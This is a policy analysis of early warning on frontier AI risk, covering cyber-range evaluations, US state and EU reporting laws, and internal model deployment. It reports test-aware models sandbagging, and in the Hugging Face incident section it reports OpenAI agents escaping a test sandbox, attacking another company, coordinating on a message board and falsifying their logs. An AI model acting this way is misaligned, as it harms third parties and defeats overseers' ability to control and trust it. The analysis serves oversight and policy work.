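UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's models in late 2026 are rare evidence of how sensitive this kind of testing is. The institute needed a harder range than The Last Ones because models were catching up with it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that summer, could complete nearly all of The Last Ones. Once the best models pass a test almost every time, it cannot show whether the next one is better.

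The new range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for the model to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

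*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the task, in which the model started on a computer connected to the network but had no user account. It had to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator of the research department's Windows systems, which would give it control of those systems. The testers stated this goal and offered no hints.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
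|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Although 12 runs is a small sample, a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them, so GPT-6.2 Astra can very probably solve this range at least three times out of four. Both successful models also formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before on its ranges.

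Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team watched for intruders. One of Windows' stronger defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. But larger budgets, better tools or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

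These caveats weaken any claim about what the models could do to a real company, but they do much less to explain why the models performed differently, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

The jump in test results from nothing to near-certainty between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra probably overstates the gain in ability. A long attack succeeds only if every step does, so a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap on a pass-or-fail test. Suppose, for simplicity, that an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 3% of runs (0.9^32). At 99% per step, it completes about 72%.

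Graded tests show a less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security-testing company Irregular, compares the same two models on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. (GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are rough.) That is still a sharp rise, but a series of partial scores can show an ability developing, whereas Zero Energy showed it only once a model had it. Even the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", wrote its chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

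The test of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. An official who heard the result as soon as testing ended would have had four days' notice before release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) made the result public on 1 December, 14 days after release. OpenAI's own assessment, published at launch, had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of the company's risk scale. UK AISI's result supported that rating.

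Four days is enough to tighten a model's safeguards or ask for a delay, but not to rebuild a hospital's network. Defenders may have longer to prepare for an open-weight model with the same ability, which attackers could run without any company being able to stop them. On The Last Ones, open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. If the gap is similar on Zero Energy, defenders have until roughly the middle of 2027. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

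The American window is too short to build a range like Zero Energy, which took five months. A few days were enough to run the new model through a range that already existed. If the model had been too strong for every existing test, even 30 days would not have been long enough to build and secure another such range.

### What a good test can still miss

The American benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as covered unless it was also good at hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence that these abilities do not always rise together, and so that a cyber test may not serve as a general alarm. It broke into Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time its predecessor needed, yet SecureBio found only mixed changes in its biological capabilities. CAISI's agreements are broader than the order and cover national-security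 risks in general, so the government may well be testing for biological dangers too, but the order attaches no threshold or designation to them.

Government access also depends on release. The 30 days count back from the date a company plans to share its model with partners, so a company that keeps a model for its own staff has no such date. The order lets developers consult the government about models under development, and CAISI has tested unreleased models, but in both cases the company chooses whether and when to involve the government.

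Models may also recognise a test. Some have remarked in their written reasoning that a task looked like an evaluation, and an artificial network gives them clues. Zero Energy, for example, has no real users and none of the old accounts and forgotten software that accumulate in a real company. A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise carry out, which makes its safeguards look better than they are. It might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

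However, recognising a test cannot give a model a skill it lacks, so the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy are good evidence of ability, whatever the models took the network to be. A model can still pass by exploiting a fault in the test, and the misconfigured router was a mild case. Failures are less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol most likely failed because it lacked the skill, but a government that wants to rely on a reassuring result has to rule out both sandbagging and poor elicitation. Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, or train it briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score rises sharply. They can also compare its behaviour before and after release, which CAISI's agreements allow, but by then the model is already in use.

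Finally, the framework does not cover the Chinese companies that surprised Washington in January 2025. It tests American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), and a Chinese company has little reason to show the NSA an unreleased model. CAISI evaluates Chinese models, but usually only after their release. Many of them have open weights, and earlier testing would matter most for those. It is also unclear whether the framework covers American developers of open models. The administration largely left them out when it previewed the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In August it was considering whether to extend the framework to open models, according to *SCOOP* (The Daily Signal, 2026), but an extension would not give it early access to the Chinese ones.

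## What must developers report by law, and how soon?

The American testing framework depends on a company's consent, and its timeline starts only when the company plans to share a model. A reporting law needs no consent, but its value for early warning depends on what companies must report. A company can report what a model can do before anyone is harmed, but California, New York and Illinois have attached their short deadlines almost entirely to reports of harm, which describe something that has already gone wrong.

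### The revoked federal order

The US federal government briefly required AI developers to report on capability. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to submit their safety test results and explain how they protected the model's weights. In September 2024 the department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

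DeepSeek released R1 on the same day. The order would not have required a report on R1, because a Chinese company built it and its base model used about a thirtieth of the threshold for training compute. The revocation mattered more for American models, because no other federal duty to report on models in development replaced the order's requirement. The voluntary framework of 2026 partly overlaps with that requirement.

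States have enacted their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

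In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office enforces them, starting a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Many of the details are in a voluntary document, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company following the Code complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has to show compliance another way.

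### Four laws side by side

The three American statutes share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use its definition of a critical safety incident, the kind of event developers must report.

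| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates |
| What they report | Deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer by a model | The same | The same | Also serious cyber breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
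| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks; risk summaries at release; yearly anonymised incident data from 2027 | The same, with incident data from 2028 | The same, with frameworks from 2028 and incident data from 2029; audit reports | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
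| Who checks | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts | Independent auditors from 2028; attorney general | AI Office |

All three states place heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Smaller companies that train a frontier model must also report incidents, but California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. New York does the same but allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

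The 24-hour reports go to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. For other reports, New York and Illinois appear to give developers a fifth of the time California does, and the gap may be wider in practice because the deadlines start running at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. In the other two states, the period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company in the middle of a long internal investigation could argue in California that it had not discovered anything yet, but that argument would be much harder to make in New York.

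act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's deadlines. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. (Deaths probably get longer than breaches because a breach can spread while the company is still writing its report.) The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

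Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. California's legislators reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, a sensible concern while an attack is under way. The state's emergency office, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes, may forward a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it does not have to. Whether a warning reaches CAISI or the NSA therefore depends on that office's officials.

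### Who checks the reports?

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

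The audit leaves a gap for early warning because it covers the section of the Illinois act on frameworks, risk summaries and similar documents, but not the separate section on the duty to report incidents. An auditor would look at incidents only indirectly, through the framework's required description of how the company identifies and responds to them.

A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not. That leaves checking largely to outsiders, who compare a company's published framework with its conduct. In February 2026 a watchdog group did this and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the accusation and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders can catch only breaches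 that show up in public documents, so they can do little about an incident that a company never reports.

### What the laws reveal about capability

In the three states, the main public document about a model's capability is the transparency report. In it, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the lead time can be zero. The laws define deployment as giving a model to a third party, and separate, confidential reports cover the risks of internal use.

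A company can choose to report on capability earlier than the law requires. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold in its safety policy and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI also paused some internal work with the model until it had better security controls, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 would not have required a public report on Astra's capabilities until OpenAI released the model.

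European regulators get somewhat more information in advance. A company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a report on the model, its risks and the measures against them before placing the model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The AI Act also gives the Commission three ways to act on a model's capability before harm occurs.

When a company notifies the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold, it may also argue that the model, unusually for its size, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument, but either way the two sides have to discuss what the model can do as well as how much computation went into it.

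**Designation.** An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider before it designates a model below the threshold. Besides compute, the list includes benchmark results, the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

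A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but nobody has classified it that way. The Commission may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model, but it does not have to act.

Companies have almost certainly used the first route, because leading models have long exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Neither the Commission nor the panel appears to have announced using either of the other two. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so a designation should eventually become public, but an alert could remain confidential.

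In principle, alerts come closest to the definition of early warning given at the start. The panel can raise one before any harm has occurred, whether or not the model meets a compute threshold, and the alert goes straight to an authority with power to act. But the panel can raise an alert only about something it has noticed, and it may have little information about unreleased models.

### Why incident reports arrive late

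The American definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or steals or alters them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The laws define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
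4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The first three categories apply only when harm results. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category, even though it would be among the most important things an official could learn that year. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some of the categories to events that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

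A report of this kind always comes after the event it describes. If a model causes an injury on 1 March and its developer discovers the cause on 20 March, California's deadline is 4 April, 34 days after the injury. The report could still be an early warning of the next incident, but only after someone has been hurt. Only the fourth category covers a sign that can appear before any harm, and it has several conditions.

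### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The first serious test of SB 53 came about six months after it took effect. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. The models were running as agents, able to use software tools and work through a long task without supervision. They escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

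About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises. They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards, as testers often do, to measure their full ability, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

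| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having stopped the intrusion, makes it public |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 10 August | A state official tells legislators that the incident was not reportable under SB 53 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on the incident |
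| 30 September | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI later said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities but did not say when, so some officials may have known before 21 July.

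In late August, an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board and left notes there for one another, and that some had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, points out how little the investigators were able to examine. OpenAI limited them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its handling of the incident. They could describe what the agents had done but not say whether OpenAI should have acted on the signs in May.

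#### Why no report was due

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He is clearly right about three of the four categories, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the incident was reportable under the deception category. SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", although KQED and Mission Local both report that the law does not cover evaluations at all. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and falsifying logs to mislead the developer is a different behaviour, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The incident would still have had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state may have thought that it did not. A spokesperson for the office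 said only that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act uses the same four categories. California's 15-day deadline was not the problem either. If OpenAI discovered its models' role on 21 July, a report would have been due by 5 August, two weeks after the company had disclosed it publicly. The law's narrow coverage mattered more in May. If it had covered a model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone, and the irregular activity that month was such an escape, a report due by mid-June at the latest would have warned the state weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have understood the activity at the time, but a duty to report would have given it a reason to investigate.

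The EU's rules fit the incident better. The Code's five-day category covers cyberattacks even if no one is injured. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was reaching customers that summer, though another had not yet been released. It is less clear whether the duty to report covers an internal test in the United States. Even if OpenAI did report to the AI Office, the Code did not require it to publish the report.

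Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but the bill's text supports his claim. It would have required developers to report a model acting autonomously without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if no such harm had occurred.

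OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. New York might be able to move faster, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements without another statute. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the requirement doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

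#### What the lawsuit added

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, which long predate SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants a court to order changes at the company, make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations and fine it $2,500 for each violation.

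OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident. If the definitions are the same, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. The law did not necessarily require OpenAI to report any of them, because SB 53 makes losing control of a model reportable only if someone is hurt or the deception category applies.

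Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. Members of the public, including victims such as Hugging Face, can also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the same definition applies.

### Employees as a source of warning

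SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. These employees do not have to wait for the company to decide that it has an incident. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Since the danger can lie in the future, an employee can report a capability before it does any damage. An OpenAI employee alarmed by the agents' behaviour in May could have done so, if the danger already seemed specific enough.

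If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. Internal reporting may help resolve some problems early, but it does not alert anyone outside the company.

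However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices a startling new ability may well not qualify, and late amendments to the bill removed contractors. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report violations, but building a very capable model is not a violation.

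An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill had nearly the same whistleblower protections as California's law, and the enacted law keeps that version's definition of a covered employee. New York's act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, companies that sign the Code commit to protecting whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The EU's general whistleblower directive also covers breaches of the AI Act.

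In California, the report would normally reach the attorney general, whose lawyers would have to judge a technical claim about a model they cannot test. As with incident reports, the law allows but does not require them to pass it to the federal government, where CAISI has people who could evaluate it.

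## What do outsiders learn about models used only inside the companies that build them?

AI companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else gets them, so their own employees are usually the first to notice a new capability. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. The model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The public learned about it during that time only because Anthropic accidentally leaked its plans.

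### Why internal use comes first

A model is useful to its developer before it is ready to sell. Developers save copies of a model during training, and engineers can start working with an early copy while training continues. Customers have to wait for the finished model and for the filters and refusals that stop it from helping criminals. Employees can work without many of these safeguards because the company knows who they are and controls the computers they use, as Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

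A company may also give its internal models powers it would not give the models its customers use, such as reading its private code, starting training runs or directing other AI systems. These powers can make a model more dangerous inside the company than outside, and also more valuable. If the model speeds up research on the next one, the company has a strong reason to start using it at once and little commercial reason to tell anyone.

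Outsiders can learn about a released model whether or not the developer cooperates, because customers complain about it, researchers experiment with it and rivals compare their own models with it. They see almost no signs of a model used only internally. Such a model may not even have a fixed version to describe, because the company can retrain it or connect it to new tools at any time.

Researchers disagree about which models count as internally deployed. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as use only within the organisation that built the system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition suits early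 warning better. Under the narrow one, Mythos Preview would have stopped counting as soon as the first outside company received it, although Anthropic kept using it heavily for research.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

According to Anthropic's own documents, the company saw early signs during training that the model would be very capable. It was worried enough to arrange a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had not done this for any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests, dates the first early version's internal release to 24 February, after that review.

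| Date in 2026 | Days since 24 February | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic makes an early version available to its staff |
| 26 March | 30 | A leak reveals the model, and Anthropic confirms it |
| 7 April | 42 | Anthropic announces the model and a limited release |
| 21 April | 56 | Axios reports that the federal cyber-defence agency still has no access |
| 28 April | 63 | California's cybersecurity centre issues a bulletin about the model |
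| 4 June | 100 | News that about 150 more organisations are getting access |

Anthropic was therefore using the model internally 42 days before the announcement and 30 days before the leak. It probably knew more than the public for longer than either figure, since the signs during training came earlier. But the 24 February version was an early one, and the published dates do not show when staff first realised how well it could hack.

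#### The leak

Two security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store, and Fortune told the company. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of the files, a draft blog post about a new model. The draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic blamed human error for the exposure. It confirmed that the model was its most capable yet and that a small group of customers was already testing it.

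An attentive reader could therefore have known the central claim 12 days before the announcement. But the leaked post was a draft for a product launch, and critics often accuse AI companies of using ominous warnings as marketing, so a sceptic could reasonably have waited for the test results in the system card, released on 7 April.

#### What governments heard

Officials learned about the model's capabilities before the public did, but it is unclear how long before. According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, Anthropic told reporters that it had briefed senior US officials on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release". If "external release" includes giving access to the customers who were testing the model by 26 March, the first briefing took place within 30 days of the start of internal use. If it means the announcement,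 the briefing could have come as late as 6 April. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported on 7 April that Anthropic had already privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks.

Anthropic says it briefed agencies including CAISI and CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency. This was an early warning by the definition used so far, because it described a real capability and reached people who could act before criminals had the model. But it rested entirely on the company's word. Anthropic offered to help the government evaluate the model, but according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, it was unclear on launch day whether the government was accepting the offer.

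Two weeks later, CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the NSA was using it, but CISA had no access, according to Axios's *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Infrastructure operators usually turn to CISA for advice, which it had to give without having tried the model. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had just told Congress that resources were "more limited than I would like". The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a judge had temporarily blocked the designation. Axios could not establish whether CISA's staffing and resource problems explained the delay.

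Some foreign officials reacted publicly only after the announcement. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reports that the governor of the Bank of England named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk on 15 April, and that a group run by the Bank was arranging an emergency briefing for the heads of Britain's eight largest banks.

#### A release to defenders only

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. In June the company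 added about 150 organisations, many of them operators of critical infrastructure, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026).

Companies with early access had more time to prepare than everyone else. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would match the leading ones at finding bugs in "something like six months". If he was right, any criminal would be able to run such a model about 225 days after Anthropic first used its own internally, and 42 of those days, nearly a fifth, had passed before Anthropic told the public. Losing those 42 days is a substantial setback for a hospital that needs months to replace old software. Anthropic could answer that an earlier announcement would have alerted attackers before the makers of operating systems and browsers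 had begun to fix the flaws.

### Three gaps in the law

California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were already in force when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how the rules of 2025 treat internal use: it is unclear which uses count, companies assess their models at fixed points although the models change continuously, and regulators know only what the companies tell them.

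| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which internal use counts | "Extensive" use triggers a review; the law does not define it | The same, for models with a link to New York | Systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", with an exception for scientific research |
| When the company must report again | Every quarter, and after changes it considers substantial | The same | When it judges that capabilities have changed materially |
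| What the regulator gets | Confidential risk summaries | The same, plus a register of developers | A high-level framework; detailed reports once a model is on the market |

#### Which uses count?

Section 22757.12(a)(10) of SB 53 requires large developers to describe, in their published frameworks, how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Section 22757.12(a)(4) requires them to review their assessments and safety measures when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions.

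Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees, the hours of use or how far the company depends on the results. A thousand engineers asking a model for small corrections would probably count as extensive use, but a single agent running part of the training process for a month might not, although it could do more damage. The word probably made little difference for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic described the use that began on 24 February as widespread. It would matter more for a company that gave a powerful model to a team of 20.

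Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU's AI Act covers most models in internal use. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market, which seems to exclude internal use. But under Article 3(11), a company can put an AI *system*, such as a model combined with tools and an interface, into service for its own use. Recital 97 adds that when a company builds its model into such a system, the model should count as being on the market. Article 2(6) exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper do not think this exemption protects a company that uses AI to develop commercial products faster.

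This reading is plausible, but its key boundaries are untested. It also concerns systems that a company deploys in the EU, so it may not cover a model that only engineers in California use.

#### What happens between reports?

Every three months, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (SB 53, section 22757.12(d)). New York will require the same. These are the most frequent routine reports in any of the laws that Kwon and Casper compare.

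Quarterly filing still leaves long gaps. If a company files every 91 days, a 42-day period like the one before the Mythos announcement has only a 46% chance (42 ÷ 91) of including a filing date. Anthropic's might have included one, since a summary dated 31 March would have reached California a week before the announcement.

But the summary might not have included what defenders needed to know, which was how much damage a criminal could do with such a model. It has to cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. The main risk of that kind is that the model might undermine the company's systems or research, and Anthropic's public assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), calls this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A company could write an honest and complete summary of its internal risks without mentioning what a criminal could do with the model.

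Between reports, the company decides which changes are important enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but no single change was large enough to require a report. The European Code of Practice links updates to events instead of dates. Measure 7.6 requires a new report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools or more computing power to produce its answers. This would catch a sudden jump sooner than a quarterly report, but the company still judges whether the change is material.

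Anthropic's voluntary reports had a similar problem with timing. The company's first Risk Report, in February 2026, discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, although staff began using the much stronger Mythos Preview that same month. Anthropic's policy is to cover internal models in these reports if they may pose risks beyond those of its public models. The company may not yet have judged that Mythos Preview met this condition when it completed the report, and a report that describes a single date can't include later judgements.

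#### What can the regulator check?

The California and New York laws require summaries, not the test data behind them, and they give the state no technical means of checking what a company writes. For a model in purely internal use, Kwon and Casper expect the EU's AI Office to receive mainly the company's safety framework, a high-level description of procedures, instead of the detailed report that it gets before a market release. (This fits poorly with their reading of Recital 97. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should owe the detailed report too.)

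Officials have to know that a model exists before they can ask about it, so giving them powers to demand more information does not solve the problem. For example, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but its main sanction is a ban on releasing the model. A company that never releases the model could ignore such a demand for years unless an employee reported it. Officials will at least learn from New York's register which companies to ask, but the register will not list those companies' internal models.

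The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) belongs to the same emergency office that receives the quarterly summaries. Its bulletin of 28 April on Mythos Preview, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), lists only public sources, including the system card and a Reuters report, and dates the model's release to 14 April, a week after the actual date. The centre may have held confidential information that it could not use in a public document, but nothing in the bulletin suggests that SB 53 had given the state's cyber defenders early warning of the model.

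### What companies could disclose

The laws leave open what a useful report on internal models would contain. Charnock and colleagues propose a list in four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | What this could show |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public benchmarks; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal computation that goes to running them | Whether capability has jumped |
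| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on the training process a human expert reviews | How far the company relies on them |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring; scores on tests of misaligned behaviour | Whether the company would notice if something went wrong |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to alarming behaviour | Who is responsible, and who could misuse the models |

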